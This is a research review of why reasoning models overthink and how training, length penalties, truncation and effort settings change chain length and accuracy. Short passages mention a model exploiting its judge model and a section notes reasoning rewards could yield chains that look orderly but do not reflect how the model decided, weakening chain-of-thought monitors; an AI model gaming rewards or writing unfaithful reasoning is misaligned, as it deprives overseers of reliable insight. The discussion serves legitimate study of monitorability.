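Many small reasoning models learn by imitating the reasoning chains of a stronger model, a method called distillation. Zhai and colleagues argue that a student inherits unlimited reasoning time from a teacher trained with an outcome reward. This doesn't follow, because the student imitates finished chains, which all stop. But they also found that the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output clearly resembles R1.

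For each of four models, one study ranked the seven subjects in MATH500 by how redundant the model's reasoning chains were. The rankings for R1 and its student had a correlation of 0.89, the highest of any pair, while those for R1 and Qwen3 had a correlation of only 0.07. Seven subjects is a small sample, but this is what we would expect if the student inherited its pattern of redundancy from R1.

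However, the student didn't copy the length of R1's chains. Among correct answers, its chains were shorter than R1's on the easy GSM8K problems (an average of 5.5 steps, compared with 12.0) and longer on MATH500 (32.4 steps, compared with 21.3).

A student model's ability also affects how long it reasons. Wu and colleagues tested three Qwen models of different sizes trained on R1's output. On MATH500, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 3,557 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model 4,026 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 5,483. The smallest model was also the least accurate. It may have reasoned longest because it had learned to keep searching as R1 does, but found the answer less often.

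Nous Research saw a more extreme case in its Hermes 4 models, which it trained by supervised fine-tuning. No training example was longer than about 16,000 tokens, according to *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Yet the 14-billion-parameter version filled its entire 40,960-token context on 60% of its attempts at LiveCodeBench programming problems and 28% of its attempts at AIME 2024.

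Short examples therefore don't guarantee short chains. Once a chain passes 16,000 tokens, the model has seen no examples of how to stop at that length, which may be part of the problem. The larger versions, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, needed no correction. They were built on Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Qwen3, so either size or the starting model could explain the difference.

The team then tried to teach the 14-billion-parameter model to stop at 20,000 tokens. They collected 10,709 of its own chains that had run past that point, cut each one at 20,000 tokens, and added the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by an answer. They mixed these samples with some of the original training data. As a control, they replaced the truncated chains with 10,709 random samples from the original data. The table shows how often the model was still reasoning after 32,768 tokens.

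| Test set | Trained on random samples | Trained on long chains |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 34.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 17.6% | 34.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.2% | 39.7% |

Every long chain in the training data stopped at 20,000 tokens, but the model learned to write longer ones. Teknium and colleagues guess that certain phrases, such as a repeated "Alternatively", lead to more reasoning, and that selecting long chains teaches the model to write these phrases more often. They also saw loops and nonsense in the long chains, but didn't measure how common these were.

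A further run supports part of the guess. When the team used the same long chains but let the model learn only from the end markers, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit in at most 0.6% of cases. The text of the long chains must therefore have taught the model to continue.

The experiment also gives developers a reason to choose training examples carefully. Reasoning chains that solve hard problems tend to be long, so a model trained on them may learn habits that it also applies to easy questions.

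### When reinforcement learning shortens chains

Reinforcement learning can shorten the chains of models that already reason at length, as the three cases in the table show. All the models had first learned from R1's output, and Wu and colleagues tested them on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They trained the first model themselves, without their remedy for length shift, which cuts off unusually long answers during training.

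| Model and training | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, training limit of 8,192 tokens | 15,498 | 6,879 | 30.0% | 51.5% |
| 1.5B (DeepScaleR), training limit raised from 8K to 24K | 15,498 | 9,430 | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 7B, trained with a variant of GRPO | 13,088 | 9,983 | 55.1% | 57.6% |

The token limit probably accounts for part of the reduction. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains averaged nearly twice the first run's training limit, so many of them would have received no reward. The limit's effect is clearer in another pair of runs, both with the remedy. With a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, the same model's AIME chains averaged 3,342 tokens instead of 5,151, and its accuracy was nine points lower.

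Chains can also get shorter in training because short ones are more often right. Hassid and colleagues found this across repeated attempts at the same question, and Wang and colleagues found it with 128 attempts per question, even in DeepScaleR, which had already been through reinforcement learning. An outcome reward therefore favours shorter chains in such a model, as *When More is Less* predicts.

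The reverse happens when a model starts with chains that are too short, as R1-Zero did. Both changes can occur in one training run. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which a model's outputs shortened while it picked up basic skills, then lengthened as it learned to plan and reflect.

These results are compatible with length shift if the model in that experiment started with short chains, as a base model normally would. A shared habit of writing shorter chains can also spread across problems. DeepScaleR's answers to MATH500 fell from 5,483 to 3,102 tokens, although the model already solved 84% of these problems before training and most of its chains were probably well below the limit.

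### What is specific to reinforcement learning

Models can learn to reason for too long without reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lengthened a model's answers to questions it could already solve, and Hermes 4 ran past its limit after being trained only on examples. Backtracking seems to come from pretraining.

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing habits according to which chains succeed, so whether the model writes more or less depends on where it started, the token limit and the difficulty of the training questions. A base model with short chains and hard questions will probably write more, while a distilled model with very long chains and a tight limit will probably write less.

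Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also teaches a model nothing about length on questions it always gets right. Supervised fine-tuning could teach this by including short answers to easy questions for the model to imitate.

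## Can training or decoding fix it, and at what cost?

Remedies that change how a model generates its answer, without retraining it, have gained little so far. Early stopping saves tokens but rarely raises accuracy, the thought-switching penalty usually adds a point or two of accuracy, and parallel thinking works best when a program can compare the answers. Retraining changes how long the model reasons by default and has produced much larger token savings.

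### Training on shortened chains

Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own output. They sampled ten responses to each problem in a mathematics training set and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest correct responses averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259, so the model could already solve these problems with far fewer tokens than it sometimes used.

Training the model to imitate the shortest responses made its answers on MATH500 only 2% shorter. Preference training, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected response to the same problem, worked better. With the shortest response preferred and the longest rejected, SimPO, the best of three preference methods, cut tokens by 22%.

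The shortest responses still contained an average of 2.5 solutions, so the team also tried shortening the preferred examples. One version ended at the first correct solution. Another also kept the second correct solution, to preserve the model's habit of checking. A third stopped before the first solution that repeated an earlier method. The table shows the results on MATH500.

| Preferred example | Tokens | Accuracy |
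|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2,408 | 93.0% |
| Shortest response | 1,872 | 92.4% |
| Cut after the first correct solution | 1,016 | 91.0% |
| Cut after the second correct solution | 1,331 | 92.8% |
| Solutions with new methods only | 1,286 | 91.8% |

Chen and colleagues chose the version with two correct solutions. They report that it cut tokens on MATH500 by 48.6%, but their detailed results give 44.7%. The 48.6% matches their result on ASDIV, the elementary-school set. On MATH500, the model got one more problem wrong out of 500.

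On GSM8K, tokens fell by 46% and accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.0%. On GPQA's science questions, tokens fell by 35% and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.1%. On AIME 2024, tokens fell by 46% and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30, which is too little data to establish a loss of accuracy. But the model shortened its answers to contest problems and school arithmetic by the same proportion, so it had not learned to save tokens for harder questions.

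### Penalizing length

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct approach, which is to make length part of the reward. The simplest length penalty is:

reward = 1 − γ × L if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Here L is the number of tokens and γ is a small constant. If γ is 0.0001, a correct chain of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9 and a correct chain of 6,000 tokens gets 0.4.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in this reward. One appears when some of the sampled chains are wrong. Suppose a model writes eight chains and only two are correct, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. These two get rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, so the group's average is 0.125. They are 0.475 and 0.275 above the average, whereas without the penalty each would be 0.75 above it. The penalty therefore reduces the credit even for the shorter correct chain.

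This fault matters less in GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. After that step, the shorter chain scores 2.14 and the longer one 1.24, compared with 1.73 each without the penalty. The average score for a correct answer barely changes.

Dividing by the spread does more damage on easy questions. If all eight chains are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference however small γ is. Four chains of 300 tokens and four of 320 would get rewards of 0.970 and 0.968. After the division, they score +1 and −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong, so training pushes the model as hard to save 20 tokens as it would to get the answer right.

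The other fault that Peng and colleagues describe is that γ is the same for every question. A penalty strong enough to matter suppresses the long chains that hard questions need, and they argue that a penalty mild enough for hard questions is too weak for easy ones. To avoid both faults, they separate length from correctness. Their method compares a correct chain's length only with the lengths of the other correct chains, then weakens the penalty on hard questions:

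length penalty = β × (n/N) × (length score of this chain − average length score of the other correct chains)

The length score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for chains longer than the average correct one. N is the number of chains sampled, n is the number that are correct, and β sets the overall strength. With two correct chains out of eight, the penalty is a quarter as strong as when all eight are correct.

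The experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output and DeepScaleR, its further-trained version.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| 1.5B, outcome reward | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| 1.5B, fixed penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
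| 1.5B, scaled penalty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR, original | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| DeepScaleR, outcome reward | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 |
| DeepScaleR, fixed penalty | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| DeepScaleR, scaled penalty | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

The fixed penalty removed 87% of DeepScaleR's tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by nearly ten points, so it was not too weak on easy questions. This fits the arithmetic above better than it fits the argument of Peng and colleagues. The scaled penalty cut DeepScaleR's tokens on GSM8K by 60% with no loss of accuracy, though the other model's tokens fell by only 28%.

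The differences on AIME 2025 are small for a set of 30 problems, but one comparison supports weakening the penalty on hard questions. Removing the factor n/N while keeping the rest of the method lowered the first model's accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9%, below the 25.0% it reached with an outcome reward and no length penalty.

### When a penalty makes the model stop reasoning

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more extreme failures after applying two published length rewards to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were not reasoning models to begin with. One reward, which adjusts the score along a cosine curve as the answer gets longer, shrank Llama-3.1-8B's average answer from 697 tokens to 9 and lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 9.5%. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the model scored 25.8% with answers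 of about seven tokens, which is roughly what guessing would achieve.

Wang and colleagues call this "length collapse". The total reward keeps rising while the answers shrink, so a developer who watches only the reward would miss the problem. With a third method, they observed "training collapse", in which reward and length both fall sharply.

The second reward they tested comes from Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 model, and its design helps explain such failures. It adds a length term to the outcome reward. Long wrong answers lose up to half a point and short ones lose nothing, so on a question the model can't solve, it scores highest by giving a short wrong answer. With this reward, Llama-3.1-8B's answers shrank to 98 tokens and its accuracy fell to 13.3%.

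To prevent this, Wang and colleagues multiply the two parts of the reward instead of adding them, so a wrong answer gets no reward, whatever its length. They also replace the token count with a score from a second model they trained to rate how concise a solution is. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 42.5% with this reward, compared with 39.3% with an outcome reward, and its answers were 20% shorter.

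Most of that gain comes from AMC 2023, where the model solved 22 of 40 contest problems instead of 17. On MATH500 it lost 2.2 points. Using a second model as judge also brings back the risk that the trained model will exploit its judge, which DeepSeek avoided by using fixed rules for R1.

A length penalty can also fail by leading the model to split its reasoning into more steps. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter chat model on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, its chains averaged 27 steps and 3,513 tokens. O1-Pruner, a penalty on tokens, left the length almost unchanged but raised the number of steps to 52. LCPO, another token penalty, raised the number of steps to 142 and the length to 5,009 tokens. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points with O1-Pruner and 0.9 with LCPO.

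Song and colleagues suggest that the model kept up its accuracy by working through many tiny steps. In many of these chains, each idea gets very little text, which looks more like underthinking than efficient reasoning. They propose penalizing the number of steps rather than the number of tokens, with short steps penalized more than long ones. This brought the average down to 21 steps and kept overall accuracy within 0.3 points of the unpenalized model. But it saved only 1% of the tokens with one training algorithm and 6% with another, so the main benefit was avoiding the harm that the token penalties did.

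### Dynamic Outlier Truncation

Wu and colleagues, who identified length shift, leave length out of the reward formula altogether. Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, changes a few of the sampled chains before the program calculates the GRPO update:

1. The model writes 32 chains for a question, and the program grades them.
2. If any chain is wrong, the program changes nothing.
3. If all 32 are right, it calculates their average length μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much the lengths vary), and sets a limit of μ + 3σ.
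4. It cuts any chain that exceeds the limit by at least 32 tokens.
5. It grades the cut chains again. A chain that has lost its final answer now counts as wrong.
6. GRPO then updates the model as usual.

For example, suppose 31 chains have 1,000 tokens each and one has 5,000. The average is 1,125 and the standard deviation is about 696, so the limit is about 3,213 tokens. The program cuts the long chain there, before it reaches an answer. Without the cut, all 32 rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the question. With it, the long chain scores −5.57 and each of the others +0.18, so training strongly discourages the long chain.

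The method needs large groups. In a group of eight chains, none can be more than about 2.65 standard deviations above the average, so the rule would never cut anything. Lowering the limit isn't an easy fix, because training collapsed when Wu and colleagues set it at one or two standard deviations.

The program cut fewer than 0.5% of the chains, but average length fell across all questions. The team's explanation of length shift predicts this, since a change in a shared habit should affect easy and hard questions alike. The effect also extended to other subjects. With the stricter of two versions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics but used 67% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench programming problems, and its accuracy there rose from 16.4% to 21.7%.

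The maximum chain length during training is 8,192 tokens for one version and 4,096 for the other. All the original models in the table are Qwen models trained on R1's output.

| Model | Version | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Original | 30.0% | 15,498 | 84.0% | 5,483 |
| 1.5B | 8K limit | 52.2% | 5,151 | 89.9% | 1,423 |
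| 1.5B | 4K limit | 43.1% | 3,342 | 89.2% | 1,249 |
| 7B | Original | 55.1% | 13,088 | 92.2% | 4,026 |
| 7B | 8K limit | 62.6% | 4,903 | 94.3% | 1,293 |
| 7B | 4K limit | 54.8% | 2,958 | 93.4% | 1,008 |
| 32B | Original | 72.4% | 10,299 | 94.3% | 3,557 |
| 32B | 8K limit | 73.2% | 4,151 | 95.0% | 1,369 |
| 32B | 4K limit | 65.3% | 2,622 | 94.5% | 861 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize the smallest model with the 4K limit, which used 78% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 while its accuracy rose by 13.1 points. Truncation probably contributed little to the accuracy gain, since DeepScaleR, which was trained on the same problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, already reached 40.3%.

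The team's own control for the 8K version supports the same conclusion. Without truncation, the smallest model's accuracy was nearly the same (51.5%), and most of the reduction in tokens still occurred. Truncation itself shortened the chains by a quarter with no measurable loss of accuracy, which is useful but much smaller than the headline figures.

Restricting the cuts to questions the model always gets right helps preserve accuracy. When the program also cut outliers in groups with some wrong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 52.2% to 47.8% and the chains were hardly any shorter.

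As a side effect, truncation quickly made the model's use of words such as "wait" almost fixed, which leaves little variation for reinforcement learning to select from. To correct this, the team added a term that slows change at the tokens most affected by the training. Without this term, accuracy was 47.9% and the chains were longer.

Wu and colleagues expect the method to be hard to apply to the strongest open models. Truncation relies on variation in a model's answers, and these models have had so much training that their answers to publicly available questions hardly vary.

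### Rewarding parts of a chain

An outcome reward treats every token in a chain alike. If a chain reaches the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one, GRPO makes the whole chain less likely, including the part that solved the problem. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain wherever the model states an answer, and rewards or penalizes each segment according to whether the answer at its end is right.

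Suppose a model writes the correct answer at token 3,000, confirms it at token 4,000, and then changes its mind and finishes with a wrong answer at token 7,000. The method gives each part a different score:

- **Up to the first answer:** a weak positive score, because this reasoning worked.
- **From 3,000 to 4,000:** a positive score. If the model confirmed the same answer again and again, each repetition would earn less.
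- **From 4,000 to 7,000:** a negative score, which grows to as much as three times its starting strength towards the end of the segment.

The chain as a whole also gets more credit than one that never found the answer. Removing this partial credit, the most important component, lowered the main test model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 57.5% to 54.6%.

The main test model was a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia. It averaged 55.7% before training, 57.0% after ordinary GRPO and 58.1% after DR-GRPO, a variant that removes a bias in how GRPO treats length. Adding segment credit to DR-GRPO raised this to 59.5%. Lee and colleagues say in their conclusion that their method achieved the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but their results show 50.3% for DR-GRPO alone and 47.5% for the combination.

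With segment credit, the model abandoned an approach 41% less often than with DR-GRPO alone, judging by phrases such as "let me try another way", but its answers were almost exactly as long. The method therefore helps with harmful overthinking and premature switching but does little to reduce unnecessary length. It also requires answers that a program can find in the text and check, which limits it to subjects such as mathematics and programming.

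Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, reward the content of the reasoning as well as the answer. Their models answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Models that reasoned before answering often did worse than models that answered directly, and longer reasoning made the results progressively worse. The total reward gives five points for a correct answer and adds smaller terms, each with a weight of one:

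- the answer has the required format;
- the reasoning shares words with the question and the chosen answer;
- the reasoning contains words that signal structure, logic or knowledge of audio;
- the reasoning is short, with a score of 1 − length/256.

After this training, reasoning improved the models' answers. Accuracy rose with the reasoning length allowed until it reached a peak that differed between models. The best model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio on a standard benchmark of audio questions.

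Fan and colleagues conclude that inverse scaling comes from inadequate training and is not a basic limit of reasoning. Their result is good evidence that training can remove a decline in one kind of model. It doesn't show that outcome rewards cause inverse scaling in general, because the models Gema and colleagues tested differ widely in their training and in which tasks they get worse on. Fan and colleagues also cover a much narrower range of lengths, with a length term that assumes at most 256 tokens, whereas Gema and colleagues let models reason for up to 16,384.

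### The cost on hard questions

Testing only on easy benchmarks can hide the accuracy lost by shortening reasoning. With the 4K limit, Wu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model used 76% fewer tokens on MATH500, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. But its accuracy fell by 7.1 points on AIME 2024 and by 3.5 points on AIME 2025.

The reason is probably the limit itself, which acts as a hidden length penalty. The original model averaged over 10,000 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its attempts at hard training problems would have hit the limit. The smallest model had less accuracy to lose, because it originally solved only 30% of these problems. With the 8K limit, the largest model kept its accuracy while using 60% fewer tokens. Its 4K version uses 1,529 fewer tokens per answer than the 8K version, but is 7.9 points less accurate.

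Other methods show a similar pattern on hard problems. Wu and colleagues compared published models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which solves 55.1% of AIME 2024. LC-R1, which was trained with a length reward, used 42% fewer tokens and scored 48.5%. For O1-Pruner, they quote another team's figures of 26% fewer tokens and a score of 49.2%. On MATH500, accuracy fell by only about two points with LC-R1 but by nearly six with O1-Pruner.

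Comparing a shortened model with the original, as most of these studies do, can also hide a loss of accuracy, because reinforcement learning often raises accuracy by itself. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same training without the pressure to be brief. When Lee and colleagues tried a simple bonus for short correct answers, their model scored 58.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 61.8% after ordinary GRPO. It beat ordinary GRPO by as much on another benchmark, so the two averages were almost equal despite the loss on AIME.

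### The cost to oversight

Researchers and developers also read chains of thought to check whether a model is cheating on a test, hiding something from the user or pursuing the wrong goal. They often use a second language model, called a monitor, to do this. A shorter chain gives the monitor less text to examine.

Shortening a model's reasoning saves money but can make the model harder to oversee. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) measures how well a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and finds that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. It also notes that a developer could replace a larger model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model could be just as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more computation overall.

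How much a remedy weakens oversight should depend on which text it removes. If a model has worked out that 2 + 3 = 5, twelve more solutions give a monitor almost no new information, and cutting them would do little harm. Length collapse is the other extreme, because a model that answers in nine tokens leaves no reasoning to read, and it may still be right often enough for a developer to keep using it. Most of the cuts in these studies fall between the two. The researchers judged their models mainly by accuracy and length, which can't show whether a monitor would have needed the deleted text.

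Rewarding the content of a model's reasoning could also make the chain easier to read but less reliable as a record of how the model decided. The audio reward gives credit for words that signal logical structure and for words that the chain shares with the chosen answer. A model could earn this credit with text that looks orderly and supports its answer, even if it reached the answer another way. A developer could check for this by running the same monitoring tests before and after training.

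## Does more reasoning effort still backfire in the models of 2026?

Most of the experiments so far used open models from 2025. Users of the leading commercial models of 2026 choose an effort level, and the model decides how long to reason within it.

### How models set their own reasoning length

Anthropic calls the reasoning of its Claude models adaptive. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses how complex each request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer. In the same conversation, it may answer a simple factual question with no chain of thought and then reason at length about a difficult bug. It can also reason between tool calls, such as web searches or code execution.

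The effort level shifts these choices. Anthropic's system writes the level into the text the model reads before it answers, so it works more like an instruction than a limit. At "low", Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At "high", it reasons on most requests that would benefit, and at "max" there is no constraint on length. No level guarantees that Claude will reason about a given request. The only firm limit is a separate cap on total output, which cuts the model off wherever it is.

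Google's levels work similarly. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes them as relative allowances rather than guaranteed token counts, and even the lowest level may leave some reasoning on. The table shows the levels and defaults in late 2026, as listed by OpenAI, Anthropic (*Effort*) and Google (*Gemini thinking*). Many models support only some of the levels.

| Developer | Levels | Default |
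|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Medium on GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, high on other models |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high | Medium on Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash, high on Gemini 3.1 Pro, minimal on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

Some of the newest models no longer let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI rejects requests that set GPT-6 Astra's effort to "none", and Anthropic rejects requests that disable reasoning in Opus 5.5. Researchers could compare Qwen3 with and without reasoning because it has a switch to turn reasoning off, but with these newer models they can only compare more reasoning with less.

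Adaptive reasoning should reduce waste on easy questions, but developers have published few figures showing how much. The clearest is in OpenAI's 2025 *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, which compares GPT-5 with GPT-5-Codex, a version trained for programming, on requests from OpenAI employees. On the tenth of requests with the fewest tokens generated, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. On the tenth with the most, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing code.

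A fixed length penalty doesn't produce this pattern of large savings on short requests and more work on long ones. But OpenAI ranked the requests by tokens, and those with the shortest replies aren't necessarily the easiest. It also gave no accuracy figures for the two groups, so we can't tell whether the shorter replies were as good.

### What developers say about their highest settings

Adaptive reasoning has not removed overthinking, according to developers. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with high effort as the default. In the announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic said that the model often revisits its reasoning before settling on an answer, which gives better results on hard problems but can add cost and delay on simple ones. It advised users who saw overthinking to switch to medium effort.

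Two months later, the company released Opus 4.7 and described it as less prone to overthinking. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) recommended xhigh, a new level between high and max, for most programming work. The company moved its earlier warning up to max, saying that this level could improve results on very hard problems but had diminishing returns and was more prone to overthinking.

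Anthropic says in its guide to effort levels that, on most work with Opus 4.7, max adds significant cost for a small gain in quality. It can also lead to overthinking on tasks that need little intelligence or that require output in a fixed structure, such as filling in a form. Claude Fable 5.2, a later model for demanding work, gets most of the gain at high effort, and gains above that level are uneven. OpenAI also tells customers to test before they choose xhigh, but it is less cautious about its top setting, max, and suggests that those who already use xhigh test whether max does better.

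Neither company has published the test results behind this advice. Still, both charge by the token, so they have little commercial reason to discourage people from using the most expensive settings unless the extra tokens often buy very little. (They may also want to limit the load on their computers, which would be a reason to exaggerate.)

### Scores at different effort levels

The highest effort setting may not always be the best one. The blog post *Opus 5 xhigh vs max effort* estimates scores from the positions of points on a chart by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models at several effort levels. By these estimates, Opus 5 does slightly worse at max than at xhigh, while the scores of Opus 4.8 and Fable keep rising up to the highest setting. Reading scores off a chart is imprecise, so the small dip could be measurement error or noise in the benchmark. If the dip is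 real, a user who chose max because it was the best setting for Opus 4.8 would pay more on Opus 5 for a slightly worse result.

A low cap on output can also create this kind of dip. Anthropic says that Claude is more likely to use up its cap at high effort and above. If a test sets the cap too low, the model will run out of room to finish some answers at the highest settings, as happened with some of the longest chains in the academic studies.

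### FutureSearch's test on research tasks

The most detailed comparison comes from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. In *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, Mühlbacher (2026) reported how models did on the company's Deep Research Bench, which has more than 150 web research tasks such as finding datasets, checking facts and extracting numbers. He published the results in February and updated them in March.

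| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low | Cost per task, high | Seconds per task, low | Seconds per task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 | 413 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 | 159 | 461 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 | 390 | 631 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 | 526 | 582 |

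GPT-5 also ran at medium effort, where it scored 48.6% at $0.35 and 469 seconds per task. Of the four models, one scored higher at the highest effort setting, one tied and two scored lower. The one that scored higher, Opus 4.6, is also the only one released in 2026. The post gives GPT-5's drop as 3 points, but the scores differ by 1.5 points, which is 3% of the low-effort score.

Mühlbacher gives no margins of error, and the differences are too small to rule out chance. If a model had an even chance of getting each of 150 tasks right, its score would typically move by about four points from one run to the next. Partial credit, repeated runs, or tasks that the model always gets right would make the scores steadier, but the largest difference between low and high effort is only 2 points. GPT-5's steady decline over three levels is also weak evidence, because three equally good settings would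 come out in that order by chance about one time in six.

The same caution applies to the gain for Opus 4.6. The results are compatible with a small loss, a small gain or no effect in every model, so they don't support the title's claim that higher effort can reduce accuracy.

The difference in cost is much clearer. High effort made tasks 48% more expensive with Opus 4.5, 56% with GPT-5, 129% with Opus 4.6 and 180% with Gemini 3 Flash. Even with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for an extra 31 cents per task. That works out to about $16 for each additional correct answer, compared with about 45 cents for each correct answer at low effort. High effort may still be worth it if a wrong answer is expensive.

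Model choice mattered more than effort level. Opus 4.6 at low effort scored higher than GPT-5 at any effort level, and it cost slightly less than GPT-5's cheapest setting.

Mühlbacher suggests that the models did worse with more effort because they doubted good early findings, followed up sources of little value, and added so many qualifications that simple answers became unclear. He argues that the difficulty in research tasks is finding the information, so more deliberation doesn't help. These explanations are plausible, and the first resembles harmful overthinking. But he doesn't report how often each happened, and the size of the drop in performance is uncertain.

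### Effort also changes what an agent does

When a model works as an agent, using tools to complete a task in many steps, the effort level affects more than its chain of thought. Anthropic says it affects every token Claude produces, including tool calls and ordinary replies. It has an effect even when reasoning is off. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one and starts work without announcing a plan. At higher levels, it may make more calls, explain its plan first and write longer summaries of what it changed.

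This makes comparisons between effort levels hard to interpret. Suppose an agent runs five searches at low effort and twenty at high effort, and its answers get slightly worse. The cause could be the extra reasoning or a misleading page it found on the fifteenth search. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. FutureSearch's test has this problem, and any other test that varies only the effort level would too.

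The experiments by Gema and colleagues are better evidence about reasoning length because their questions needed no tools. However, their results for OpenAI's models still depend on whatever else the effort setting changes.

In *Caution* (2026), Mühlbacher argues that the settings for OpenAI's and Google's models, unlike Claude's, mainly cap reasoning, so a customer who switches from them to Opus 4.6 at low effort may be surprised by how much less thoroughly it acts.

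The contrast seems too sharp in OpenAI's case. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with AI*, GPT-5's effort setting controls how readily the model calls tools as well as how much it reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends lowering the setting to stop an agent from exploring too much, and adds that many workflows give consistent results at medium or even low effort.

Agents can also reason instead of acting, a problem that Cuadron and colleagues described in 2025. At every step, an agent can either keep reasoning or act, and a long chain of thought that guesses at the contents of a file may be a worse use of tokens than opening the file.

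The balance between reasoning and tool use shifts between versions of a model. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 reasons more and calls tools less often than Opus 4.6, and that this gives better results in many cases. It advises developers who want more searching or file reading to explain in the prompt when and why the model should use each tool. A model can therefore lean towards reasoning without being worse overall, but some tasks will need prompting to correct for it.

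Too little effort also causes failures. Anthropic warns that with long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check at low effort. This is underthinking in the sense of too few tokens, and the obvious remedy is to raise the effort level. Anthropic likewise recommends raising the level for Opus 4.7 when its reasoning on a complex problem looks shallow, rather than asking for more care in the prompt.

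### When false alarms must be rare

Average accuracy can improve with reasoning while the results that matter to a particular user get worse. In *Reasoning's Razor* (EACL 2026), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues found this when models had to detect unsafe content and hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up. They tested ordinary language models and reasoning models, with and without extra training for the task.

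The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. A service that checks a million harmless messages a day would raise 50,000 false alarms at a rate of 5%, and 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Operators therefore often fix a very low rate and measure recall, the share of harmful messages the detector still catches. To do this, they need a score for each message, and they flag only those above a threshold.

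Chegini and colleagues found that models were more accurate overall with reasoning on. But at the low false positive rates that practical use requires, the models caught more of the bad items with reasoning off. Reasoning did better only when users could accept more false alarms.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages:

- With reasoning, the detector catches 940 harmful messages and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, so it is right 95% of the time.
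- Without reasoning, it catches 900 and wrongly flags 60, so it is right 92% of the time.

The operator now raises the threshold until only one harmless message is flagged. If the reasoning model was very confident in several of its 40 mistakes, the threshold has to rise above those scores, and most of the correctly flagged messages may fall below it too. The detector might then catch only 400 harmful messages. If the other detector gave its mistakes moderate scores, a smaller increase would remove them, and it might still catch 700.

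One possible reason for such a difference is that a chain of thought ends in a conclusion. Once the model has concluded "unsafe", it may give that verdict a probability close to 100% whether its reasoning was good or bad, so a probability threshold can do little to separate well-reasoned verdicts from badly reasoned ones.

Scoring by the probability the model assigned to its verdict worked much better at low false positive rates than asking the model to state its confidence in words. A simple combination of the two modes kept the strengths of both, but running both takes more compute than running either alone.

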